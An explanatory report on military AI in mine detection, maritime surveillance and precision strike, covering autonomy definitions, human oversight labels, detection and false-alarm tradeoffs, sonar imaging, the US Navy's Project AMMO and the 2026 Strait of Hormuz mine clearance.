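# Military AI in mine detection, maritime surveillance and precision strike: what current deployments do and who controls them

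## What these systems do and how their autonomy is described

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the seabed for mines, watch coasts and undersea cables, and guide weapons onto targets that move or hide. Most of the software performs a narrow task. Automatic target recognition marks objects of a given type, such as mines or trucks, in sonar, radar or camera data. Other programs steer vehicles. Decision-support systems gather intelligence and propose or rank targets, while people order the strikes.

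Much of this software runs on machines with nobody aboard. An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat steered remotely by people or by its own software. An uncrewed underwater vehicle is a submersible that usually follows a search track its operators planned before launch. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead. It can search or wait over an area, and it destroys itself when it strikes. People call all of these machines "autonomous", but the word doesn't specify which jobs the software does. Finding and attacking a target takes several separate jobs, and software may do only one of them.

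### From search to strike

The tasks follow roughly the same order in every use. A sensor searches an area, and software or a person detects an object, meaning only that something stands out from the background. The software or person then classifies the object, for example as a mine or a rock, or as a warship or a trawler. Someone decides what to do about it, a weapon or a clearance team acts, and somebody checks the result. This check is especially important in mine clearance, because a shipping lane is open only once people have good reason to think no mine remains.

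Militaries have their own names for these steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine, lists find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" a target is to confirm its identity and exact location. Tracking starts once the target is fixed and continues until the attackers know what the attack did. Mine hunters call their steps detecting, classifying, identifying and neutralising.

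People often misunderstand how well these systems perform because they confuse detection with classification. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that reads radar images, illustrates the difference with a ship. Detection locates a floating object in a very large image, and classification then identifies it as an oil tanker. A program can be excellent at detecting objects but poor at telling them apart, so a claim that it "finds" mines could mean that it detects objects that may be mines or that it identifies which ones are.

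The steps can also overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may handle everything from finding a target to assessing the damage, with much less coordination and a shorter approval process. This saves time, but it also removes handovers in which a second person might have caught a mistake.

### Autonomy belongs to a step

*AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)*, from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), describes an uncrewed US Navy boat that tows a sonar along pre-planned tracks. The boat largely steers itself, but a remote operator follows it by radar and camera and can redirect it around obstacles and other craft. After the boat returns, operators can search the recorded sonar data for potential mines. Other systems then neutralise whatever the operators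 find.

Some small attack drones use terminal guidance, in which software carries out the last stretch of the attack. A human pilot flies the drone by video, searches for a target, classifies it as a vehicle, for example, and decides to attack it. The software then keeps the vehicle in the camera's view and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails.

The boat may work for hours with little help and the drone for only seconds, but a mistake by the drone can kill someone. The boat's mistakes are missed or spurious contacts, and an analyst reviews the contacts it reports before anything is blown up. A single autonomy score for each machine would hide this more important difference. Engineers also built autonomy into these systems one function at a time. CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes the US military adding it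 to tracking, cueing targets for operators, timing shots and homing.

The formal definitions focus on target selection. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports the US definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that a supervisor can override also count. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a boat that only reports what it detects.

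The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, draws a similar line and explains more clearly why it matters. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC worries that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. Software that navigates, or that locks on to a target somebody has already chosen, does not raise that worry by itself, so the piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The same drone, with no change to its hardware, would become one if the pilot sent it to a stretch of road and let the software attack the first thing that resembled a truck.

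The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because they go off in response to whatever their sensors pick up. The definition therefore covers a naval mine triggered by the sound of a ship, but not the computerised boat that searches for it.

Outside these documents, people use "autonomous" loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while an update of the US policy was pending, says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Ukraine, the source of much of the evidence on attack drones, has no legal definition of the term. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for anything uncrewed. A Ukrainian announcement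 of an autonomous drone may therefore describe one that a pilot controls throughout its flight.

### In the loop and on the loop

Officials usually answer worries about these systems by placing a human "in" or "on" the loop, meaning the decision process. A system with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop can act by itself as a person watches and can stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the general idea to a 1965 review of AI for NASA and the usual weapons definitions to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report.

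DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the "loop" vocabulary. One argument against it is that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on which task the loop is taken to cover. Adaptive cruise control, for example, slows a car when traffic ahead slows. The same driver using it is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is holding a speed and a distance.

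Experts can agree on what a weapon does and still disagree on how to label its autonomy. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and works out an intercept. A human decides to fire but takes no part in the final search. DiNapoli notes that a former NATO secretary general regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. CSIS applies "human-in-the-loop" to Ukrainian practices that let operators override autonomous functions, which seems closer to "human-on-the-loop" under the Human Rights Watch definitions.

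A deeper complaint is that the labels set no standard for the person's contribution. They don't specify what the person sees, how long the person has to decide, or whether anyone can still call off the attack once it has begun. An operator watching live video of a truck may notice a child beside it, for example, but one who receives only a coordinate and the word "truck" cannot.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" may not show how much control a person has. An officer who approves a strike in ten seconds from one line on a list is "in the loop", even if nobody can recall the missile. A supervisor with a good radar picture, several minutes to act and a working stop button is only "on the loop", but may well have at least as much control.

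The on-the-loop label can also mean little when there is too little time to intervene. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* ties the label to an actual ability to intervene and deactivate the system. Yet Scharre and Horowitz, in their *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015), counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences against attacks that arrive too fast for a human to respond. The person overseeing such a defence may be able to halt it in general but still be too slow to stop any particular shot, so human control lies mostly in the choice of when and where to switch it on. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece, goes further and questions whether the people in the loop are doing anything at all, which has to be answered with evidence rather than a definition of the loop.

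### Missing real targets and marking harmless ones

What a human reviewer sees also depends on how the machine is set. Two numbers describe the setting. Detection probability is the share of real targets that the sensor and its software find. The other number is false-alarm probability, which *CT-CFAR* (2025), a paper on radar detection, defines as the share of harmless samples that the detector wrongly marks as targets.

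Mine-detection software gives each signal a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Mines tend to score higher than rocks, but the ranges overlap because some rocks look very like mines and some mines are half hidden. Lowering the threshold detects more of the mines that are hard to distinguish, but unavoidably also causes more false alarms from rocks that look like mines.

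*Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget* (Mosalli, Blouin and Aghdam, 2026) gives formulas for how the detection threshold affects false alarms and detections by acoustic sensors guarding a strait or harbour. The threshold is λ, and d is the gap between the average score of a target and that of plain noise, both measured in standard deviations of the noise. The false-alarm probability is about Q(λ), where Q(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies above x. For a weak signal, the detection probability is about Q(λ − d). For illustration only, the table applies these formulas to a seabed with 10 mines and 10,000 harmless objects, with d set at 3.

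| Threshold λ | Detection probability | False-alarm probability | Mines found, on average | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.135% | 5 | about 14 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 8.4 | about 228 |
| 1 | 98% | 15.9% | 9.8 | about 1,587 |

Detecting nearly all ten mines instead of five produces more than 1,500 extra alarms. Even at the strictest setting, almost three in four alarms are false because rocks far outnumber mines. Mine hunters therefore use the term "mine-like contact" for an object that looks enough like a mine to need a closer look, and these closer looks take up much of the work. Herman Lammers, the director of NATO's mine warfare centre, says in Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges*, "The more objects you detect, the more time you need."

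Repeated looks increase the chance of detecting a ship, but also the chance of a false alarm. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025) gives the example of a satellite sensor that has a 37% chance of detecting a ship in one look and a 99% chance of detecting it at least once in ten. If an operator accepts any single alarm from those ten looks, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per look produces about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the looks are independent.

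Better information can improve detection without adding false alarms. In the formulas of Mosalli and colleagues, d grows with the square root of listening time, so listening about 1.8 times as long would raise it from 3 to 4. At a threshold of 2, detection would then rise from 84% to 98% with no more false alarms. Because a watch officer can tolerate only so many alarms an hour, Mosalli and colleagues also cap the total and divide it among the sensors according to where allowing one more alarm would help most. In a simulated deep-water strait, this improved their measure of the barrier's strength by 14.9% with the same number of sensors and the same total of alarms.

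Detection rates for these systems can be compared only at equal false-alarm rates, because both depend on the chosen threshold. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) makes this point about inspecting structures for damage, where engineers face the same choice of threshold. A navy or company that announces 95% detection without the false-alarm rate has left out information needed to judge that figure.

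### Targets that do not wait

A mine on the seabed stays where it is, so the people who find it can usually spend a day studying the recording without losing track of the mine. An evasive target moves, hides or appears only briefly, so its known position is soon out of date. The US military has a related category, the "time-sensitive target". The *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* quotes a definition of the term that includes "fleeting targets of opportunity".

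A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h is 5 km away five minutes after a sighting. If it stayed on a known road but could have gone either way, the attackers have 10 km of road to search. If it could have driven in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the circle covers about 314 square kilometres, because doubling the delay quadruples the area.

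Every step adds to the delay. Someone has to interpret the image, approve the attack and pass on the order, and then the weapon has to fly to the target. In US doctrine, a target has a "window of vulnerability", and if the trackers lose the target, they will probably have to fix its position again or even find it again from scratch. Terminal guidance helps only at the end of the flight. According to CSIS, Ukrainian drones' software recognises targets in combat at an average range of about 1 km, which the vehicle in the example covers in one minute.

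Delay can also cause a strike to hit the wrong thing, because another car may have reached the spot or people may have gathered around the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore require identification to continue during the attack. For urgent targets, they advise doing as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance, which can save time without shortening the human review. More can be settled beforehand for a warship, which is a military object whenever someone finds it, than for a pickup truck, which may not be one.

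### How far to trust the sources

Nearly all public information about these systems comes from sources with a stake in them. A contract is strong evidence that a military bought a system but only weak evidence that the system works. Contracts also give a sense of scale. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones that CSIS says the country built that year.

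In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that a ship carrying the new American mine-clearing equipment, combined with other units, met requirements in the Middle East and could replace older ships and helicopters there. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, covering the same fiscal year, reports that the test office could not determine whether the equipment was effective because the Navy had not supplied enough data on two of its components. The certification is authoritative about what the Navy decided, but it cannot substitute for a test result, although the missing data do not show that the equipment fails.

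The wording of manufacturers' claims needs the most care. After sea trials off Boston, General Dynamics (2018) said the tests "prove" that its Knifefish underwater vehicle can detect, classify and identify mines in high-clutter environments. The Navy ran its own assessment near the entrance to Boston harbour the following year. DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV* concludes that the vehicle needed further development and that this testing gave no data on whether it could tell mines from clutter. The waters resembled those in which the developers had trained the classification software, and the targets included only a few kinds of mine, which the developers had also used. DOT&E therefore could not judge how the vehicle would perform anywhere new. Independent testing is the best evidence available, but it covers only the waters and mines in the test.

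Reporting from the field reveals breakdowns and workarounds that tests miss, but it depends on who talks to reporters. In Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), retired captains who had served on minesweepers judged the new ships less effective than the old ones. They know the work intimately, but they may also be fond of the ships they served on.

There is often no test office to consult about weapons being used in an ongoing war. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Its study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and manufacturers, who are well placed to know but have reasons to be enthusiastic. A gain that large is unlikely to be entirely exaggeration, but interviews are a poor substitute for measuring how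 much of it remains in bad weather, against decoys or with a tired crew.

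## Recognising mines on sonar: the US Navy's Project AMMO

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is a US Navy programme for keeping mine-recognition software up to date. The software marks mine-like contacts in sonar images collected by uncrewed underwater vehicles. It makes more mistakes on unfamiliar seabeds and mines, so engineers retrain it on new images. In April 2026 the Navy awarded the San Francisco company Domino Data Lab a contract of up to $99.7 million to expand this work, as Stone reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026). The company's main claims are about speed, so judging the project also requires a sense of how well such software works and what retraining can fix.

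### From survey to identification

An underwater vehicle searches an area by running parallel tracks with its sonar pointing out to each side. The tracks are close enough together that the scanned strips of seabed overlap. Software marks the mine-like contacts in the images, and a person reviews them and discards the obvious mistakes. A second vehicle or a diver then inspects and identifies each remaining contact before anyone tries to destroy it.

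Trained operators have traditionally read all the sonar images by eye. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as labour-intensive and time-consuming. Recognition software is mainly meant to make it faster.

### How sonar makes an image

Sonar sends out pulses of sound and records the echoes. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so an echo from an object 100 metres away comes back after about 0.13 seconds. A hard object on the seabed usually shows up as a bright spot with a dark patch behind it, called an acoustic shadow, where the object blocks the sound. The shadow can be much longer than the object is tall. If the sonar is 10 metres above a flat seabed, an object half a metre high and 50 metres away casts a shadow about 2.6 metres long.

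Natural features cast shadows too. The seabed-mapping software in *BenthicDINO* (2026) had trouble with rocks, partly because rocks and sand ripples both return strong echoes followed by hard shadows.

Side-scan sonar, the simpler method, adds one thin strip to the image with each pulse. Its weakness is detail along the vehicle's track. The sonar listens through an array, a row of elements that turn sound into electrical signals. The array's beam widens with distance, and two objects that lie side by side within the beam merge into one. Hansen (2013), in *Introduction to sonar*, gives the beam's angular width as the wavelength divided by the length of the array. The smallest separation the sonar can resolve along the track is therefore roughly:

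range × wavelength ÷ array length

A 1 m array operating at 400 kHz, where the wavelength is 3.75 mm, has a resolution of about 0.4 m at a range of 100 m and 0.75 m at 200 m. A metre-long object therefore spans two or three resolvable points at 100 m and little more than one at 200 m, too few to show much of its shape. A higher frequency would sharpen the image, but seawater would absorb the sound over a shorter distance. By Hansen's rough figures, sound carries about 1 km at 100 kHz but only about 100 m at 1,000 kHz.

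Synthetic aperture sonar gets around this by combining the echoes from many successive pulses, so that a short array moving through the water can match the resolution of a much longer one. Hansen's *Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Sonar* derives the resolution in a few steps. A single element of length d covers an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength. An object at range R stays in view while the vehicle travels about Rλ/d, and that distance is the length of the synthetic array. The resolution is Rλ divided by twice this length, because the transmitter and the receiver both move. R and λ cancel, leaving a resolution of d/2.

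The resolution along the track is thus half the length of one element at any range. A more distant object stays in view for longer, which lengthens the synthetic array just enough to compensate for the distance. In one system that Hansen describes, a 1.2 m receiver has 32 elements, so each is under 4 cm long and the theoretical limit is about 2 cm, roughly 20 times finer than the side-scan example at 100 m.

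The length of the whole array still matters because it limits how fast the vehicle can search. The vehicle may advance only half that length between pulses, and it has to wait for the farthest echo before sending the next one. Hansen's system reaches 200 metres on each side at 2 metres per second, so it could image almost 3 square kilometres an hour if the strips did not overlap. Position errors blur the image, so the vehicle must also know its position along the track to within a fraction of the wavelength, which is 1.5 cm in this system, and GPS doesn't work under water.

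### Training the software and moving it somewhere new

A recognition network is a mathematical function, usually with millions of adjustable numbers. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) describes a typical way of setting them. A simple detector first selects the patches of seabed that return the most sound, and each patch has a label, target or not. The network scores each patch, and the training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

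Moore and colleagues went through their training patches 40 times in this way. They got better results by starting from networks that others had trained on everyday photographs. These networks also worked better than ones trained on radar and ultrasound images, although those images look more like sonar.

The researchers drew their 500,000 patches from three regions and always tested a network on a region it had not trained on. Every network sorted its training patches almost perfectly. But in the new region, two small networks from earlier studies scored only 55 and 57 out of 100, while the best large one scored about 90. The score is average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are real targets, averaged over the possible thresholds.

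Even the figure of 90 cannot be used to predict the number of false alarms at sea, because the test had only about four harmless patches for every target, compared with 159 per target in the validation data that Moore and colleagues used to monitor training.

A network can perform worse on a new seabed because it learns any feature that separates targets from harmless objects in its training images, including features specific to the area where they were taken. On smooth sand, a crisp shadow may almost always mean that an object is man-made, but the same rule produces false alarms among boulders. The network can also miss an unfamiliar type of mine, since the mine's echo and shadow may not resemble anything it scores highly. More images from the old area won't fix either problem.

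Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the US Navy's mine warfare laboratory in Panama City, Florida, ran a test closer to real mine hunting in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*. They used sonar recordings from 148 missions at sea and reserved 26 missions in other locations for the test, which had 431 targets among 67,083 image snippets. At a threshold that found 85% of the targets, their main network missed 65 targets and wrongly marked about 640 snippets, roughly 1% of the harmless ones. Only about 366 of some 1,000 alarms were therefore real. False alarms rose steeply once the threshold was low enough to find more than about 90% of the targets.

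Zimmerman and colleagues set that threshold using the test answers, which nobody would have in a real minefield. When they tuned thresholds on other missions, the share of test targets found ranged from 77% to 93%, depending on the network. Their main network found between 69% and 91% of the targets across three sensor platforms, although the lowest figure rests on only 52 targets. A navy that relied on the average could therefore greatly overestimate how many mines the network would find with a particular vehicle.

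Published side-scan results can rest on much less data. Kwon and colleagues worked with a public collection of 1,170 images containing 437 mine-like objects and 231 other objects. Their software recognised about 91% of the mine-like objects, but the test used 86 small patches, all cut from places that people had already labelled, so the software did not have to search for anything. To make up for the shortage of real images, they added 256,000 synthetic patches to the 153,000 real ones in the first stage of training. This helped in a harder test, where the software had to sort patches into mine-like objects, other objects and plain seabed.

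### A hundred false contacts and one missed mine

Suppose an area holds 10 mines and 2,000 harmless objects, and the software detects 90% of the mines and mistakenly flags 5% of the harmless objects. On average, it flags 9 mines and 100 harmless objects, and misses one mine. Only about 8% of the flagged objects are mines. If checking each flagged object takes half an hour, the crew needs about 55 hours, 50 of them spent on harmless objects.

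A second look can either check the contacts or search the whole area again. The table shows what each option would achieve if the second look were exactly as good as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first look's.

| Procedure | Mines found, on average | Mines missed, on average | False contacts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| Check the 109 contacts and keep those marked again | 8.1 | 1.9 | 5 |
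| Search the whole area again and keep anything marked either time | 9.9 | 0.1 | 195 |

In practice, crews check contacts with a camera, a diver or sonar at short range, so they should lose fewer mines than the table suggests. But these checks cannot find the one mine in ten that the software misses, because crews check only the spots it marked. Only another search can find that mine, and searching again nearly doubles the number of false contacts.

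The figure of 9.9 also depends heavily on the assumption that the two searches miss mines independently. If the tenth mine is buried in mud, or is of a type the network has never trained on, the second search will probably miss it too. For two searches that each miss 10% of mines, the chance that both miss a given mine is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With no correlation, they leave an average of 0.1 of the ten mines. With a correlation of 0.5 they leave 0.55, and with a correlation of 1 they leave one, because the second search finds no mines that the first missed. A planner who assumes independence could therefore underestimate the number of mines left by as much as tenfold.

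DOT&E's *MH-60S Multi-Mission Combat Support Helicopter*, from fiscal year 2015, describes a similar danger with an airborne mine-detection system. If the system and its operator find a smaller share of the mines than the Navy's planning tools predict, the commander will probably underestimate the risk to ships after the clearance. In *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force*, Vianello and Giorguli, both retired from the Italian Navy, write that even after the threat is removed, shipowners and insurers need assurance that a route is safe. Without that assurance, a strait that warships can use may stay closed to trade.

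How often a second sonar pass misses what the first one missed depends on what changes between them, such as the viewing direction. Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues (2026), in *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?*, used a survey of a Norwegian coral reef in which overlapping passes had imaged 12,686 patches of seabed at least twice, often from very different directions. One patch of reef showed mounds from one direction and almost no features from another. Software judging whether a patch was coral gave the same answer on both passes 87% of the time, only slightly more often than two independent judgements of the same accuracy would have. This suggests that most mistakes did not repeat, which is encouraging for making a second pass from another direction when looking for mines, although the study tested coral.

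Running a different neural network on the same recording looks less promising. Zimmerman and colleagues compared three networks of different designs, and all three did best on the same sensor platform. They think this is due to the surveys rather than any of the networks. If a recording barely shows a mine, a different network may not help much.

### What Project AMMO changes

Retraining can correct errors caused by gaps in the training images, such as failing to recognise an unfamiliar type of mine, but the Navy's retraining process used to be slow. Doug Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, described the old process (Taylor, 2024). Operators of the Lionfish underwater vehicle had to remove its software and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later.

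In autumn 2022 the DIU signed agreements with five companies to build prototypes of a faster system. ExecutiveBiz lists the companies as Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Domino's platform connects the various tools and teams, and one of its executives calls the company "the glue" in Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). The Navy is therefore paying Domino mainly for a system in which people build, check and update recognition models, rather than for a new mine detector. The $99.7 million is a maximum, and some of it will go to uses beyond mines.

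The cycle starts with data from the vehicles. According to Stone, the software combines side-scan sonar with camera images, and the Navy can use it to monitor how well each recognition model performs, find failures and send out corrections. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* describes a tool that groups similar images, which helps developers spot a new kind of target sooner. Engineers then retrain the model, validate it, convert it to run on the vehicle's onboard computer and load it.

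This monitoring catches false alarms much more easily than missed mines. When a diver finds that a contact is a rock, the Navy has a confirmed false alarm to train on. A missed mine goes unrecorded unless another search finds it or a ship hits it.

Domino's figures for the time saved have varied. Domino Data Lab (2024) put retraining at two weeks instead of 12 months, and deployment to the vehicles at two weeks instead of six months. *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI* (2025) gives "a few days" instead of six months for an update, a cut of 97%. In *Mean time to effect* (2026), retraining and deployment each take six days, or 12 days in total if one follows the other.

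The 97% figure has some official backing, as Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* traces it to a Navy exercise in autumn 2023. That makes the two weeks in the company's 2024 announcement rather odd, though the company may have been counting different steps. Either way, a cut from months to days or weeks would be a large improvement on mailing software to engineers.

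These figures all measure how quickly a new model reaches a vehicle, not whether it detects mines better. Public evidence that the updates improve mine hunting consists of statements by officials who ran or used the project. In Verdict, Commander Shaun Lieb credits AMMO with improving the Navy's ability to detect targets, but his statement includes no detection probability or false-alarm rate.

Alex Campbell, the DIU's Navy lead, said in a Bloomberg report republished by gCaptain that the project had helped halve the time it takes to search the seabed for mines. This is the most useful official claim, and crews would care about the result, but Campbell's own office ran the project. The claim also means little without the share of mines found before and after, because crews can search faster by searching less thoroughly. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment for Stone's report on the 2026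 contract.

Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready to look for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, where the Navy was clearing mines that spring, "in a week rather than a year". This seems plausible only if the Navy already has suitable images of the Iranian mines. Zimmerman and colleagues had 2,791 target images to train on, but a navy facing a new mine may have only a handful. Collecting and labelling more could easily take longer than the retraining.

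Quick updates become more valuable as the number of vehicles grows. The Navy has 50 Lionfish and has ordered 82 more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify* (November 2026). If they all run the same model, one good correction would improve every vehicle. They would also share that model's blind spots, so sending a second Lionfish over the same ground would be a weaker check than it appears.

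### Where people remain in the process

People plan the search tracks, label the training images, decide when a retrained model is good enough to use, and review the contacts. They also decide whether to destroy a mine, at least in the systems the Pentagon is now asking companies to build. In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Navy launched a $10 million prize challenge for vehicles that can return to a known mine and neutralise it. The DIU requires the vehicle to send an operations centre enough information for positive identification, and a person must then authorise the attack.

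The performance targets in that challenge are modest. The DIU would prefer vehicles with at least a 60% chance of finding the mine again and the same minimum chance of destroying it. If the second figure applies only to mines that the vehicle has found, a vehicle that just met both targets would destroy about 36% of its assigned mines on the first attempt. Crews would often have to send another vehicle, and they would need to confirm each result before calling the spot safe.

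Human review mostly guards against false alarms. A reviewer who sees only the contacts marked by the software can reject a rock wrongly marked as a mine, but won't see a mine that the software missed. Navies can partly make up for this by having analysts read a random sample of the unmarked images, or by laying dummy mines in known positions and counting how many the software finds. Both checks use some of the time the software saves.

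## Clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas until war broke out in February 2026. Iran then said it had mined the strait. The US Navy spent roughly four months searching for the mines, partly with uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. In late August the American commander announced that the main shipping lanes were clear. The Navy has not published how many mines it found, so outsiders have to judge that announcement from indirect evidence.

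### A mined strait and no minesweepers

The war began on 28 February, and within two weeks there were reports that Iran was laying mines. Ceder (2026), in *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still saw "no clear evidence" of mines in the strait on 13 March. By then US forces said they had destroyed 16 Iranian minelaying vessels. They also bombed mine stores on Kharg Island, Iran's oil export hub. Slayton (2026), in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*, dates the mining of the main routes to early April, so it is uncertain when the mining began.

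Ceder cites a congressional report's estimate that Iran had roughly 6,000 mines. In The Maritime Executive's *Hormuz and the Era of Assymetry*, the retired Italian officers Vianello and Giorguli list moored and bottom mines of Iranian and Russian-derived design, and self-propelled mines made in China. Each type complicates the search differently. A bottom mine lies among rocks that resemble it on sonar, a moored mine floats below the surface on a tether, and a drifting mine can enter a lane after the search vehicles have left. In a steady current of half a metre per second, a drifting mine would travel about 43 km in a day.

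The US Navy had no dedicated minesweepers nearby. It had retired the four based in Bahrain in 2025, after each had served more than 30 years, and its remaining four were in Sasebo, Japan. Ships of this class had helped destroy over 1,000 mines off Kuwait during the Gulf War. The littoral combat ships that replaced the four in Bahrain carried the newer mine-clearing equipment whose effectiveness the Pentagon's test office had been unable to determine.

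### Four months of work, mostly at night

The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, according to the timeline in *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) by United Kingdom Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which tracks merchant shipping and issues warnings to it. The next day Iran warned ships about mines and advised them to take a different route. On 11 April two American destroyers passed through the strait. In *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, presented this as the start of the clearance, but said the ships were "setting conditions" for it. Destroyers are not mine hunters, and the search equipment was still on its way. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to CENTCOM, underwater drones would join in the coming days.

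CENTCOM then published few details until late August. The fullest account of the method comes from people familiar with the mission who spoke to the Financial Times. Stephen N R summarises their account in Gulf News' *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*. Uncrewed surface vessels and underwater vehicles searched the seabed for suspicious objects with high-resolution sonar. Small teams of divers then went out in inflatable boats, swam to a suspected mine, attached an explosive charge and detonated it. Robotic underwater craft could also destroy mines. The teams worked mostly in darkness, and no US casualties have been reported.

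Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, credited the clearance to Navy divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft from four branches of the armed forces but did not mention the uncrewed vehicles, according to *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026). His account is compatible with the Financial Times' version, since he may have been naming the people who took the risks. CENTCOM had announced the underwater drones in April, which makes the Financial Times' version, based on anonymous sources, more credible. But Cooper did not explain what the aircraft contributed, and neither account gives the share of mines destroyed by divers or by robotic craft.

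The role of AI is harder to establish because the Navy has not disclosed which vehicles it sent, whether they carried automatic target recognition, or how much of the sonar data people read by eye. It awarded Domino the contract for updating mine-recognition software that April, but this doesn't show that the updated software ran in the strait. The Navy also has not published how many mines any such software found or missed, or how many false alarms it raised.

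In June ships were still avoiding the main lanes, called the Traffic Separation Scheme, which keep inbound and outbound vessels apart. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships on behalf of a US-led naval partnership, said a southern route along the Omani coast was clear but the main lanes contained mines. The Maritime Executive's *JMIC Warns of Confirmed Mine in Hormuz as Uncertainties Continue* also mentions Pentagon assessments that full clearance could take up to six months. In the week to 7 August, UKMTO tracked 39 complete passages through the strait, none of them through the main lanes. It counted only ships broadcasting their position by AIS, so others may have passed unseen.

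President Trump said on 18 August that "all water mines" were gone and repeated the claim a week later, this time citing the Navy. Cooper's video followed on 27 August, about four and a half months after the destroyers' first passage.

### Why the search takes so long

The basic rate of a sonar search is simple:

area searched per hour = speed × width of the sonar strip

The speed of the vehicles used in Hormuz and the width of the strip they scan are secret, but Hansen's synthetic aperture sonar is a reasonable example. At 7.2 km/h, scanning a strip 0.4 km wide, it covers about 2.9 square kilometres an hour.

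Each main lane in the strait is about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) wide. A 50 km stretch of both lanes covers 370 square kilometres, so one vehicle would need about 128 hours to scan it once. This assumes the scanned strips have no gaps or overlaps and the vehicle never has to turn round.

Increasing the sonar's range to each side would not speed up the search much, because the vehicle would have to wait longer between pulses. With a receiver of length L, a range of R and a speed of sound c, the vehicle can advance L/2 in time 2R/c, so its top speed is Lc/(4R). Multiplying this by the width of the strip, 2R, gives a maximum search rate of Lc/2. The range cancels out because a wider strip slows the vehicle by the same proportion. With a 1.2 m receiver and sound travelling at 1,500 metres per second, the limit is 900 square metres per second, or about 3.2 square kilometres an hour. To search faster,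 a navy using this kind of sonar has to buy longer receivers or send more vehicles.

Even so, 128 hours is under six days, which seems short compared with a four-month operation. Working only at night explains some of the difference. If launching, travelling, turning and recovering the vehicle leave only four hours of scanning per night, one pass takes 32 nights. A second pass from another direction, to catch mines the first one missed, brings the total to 64 nights.

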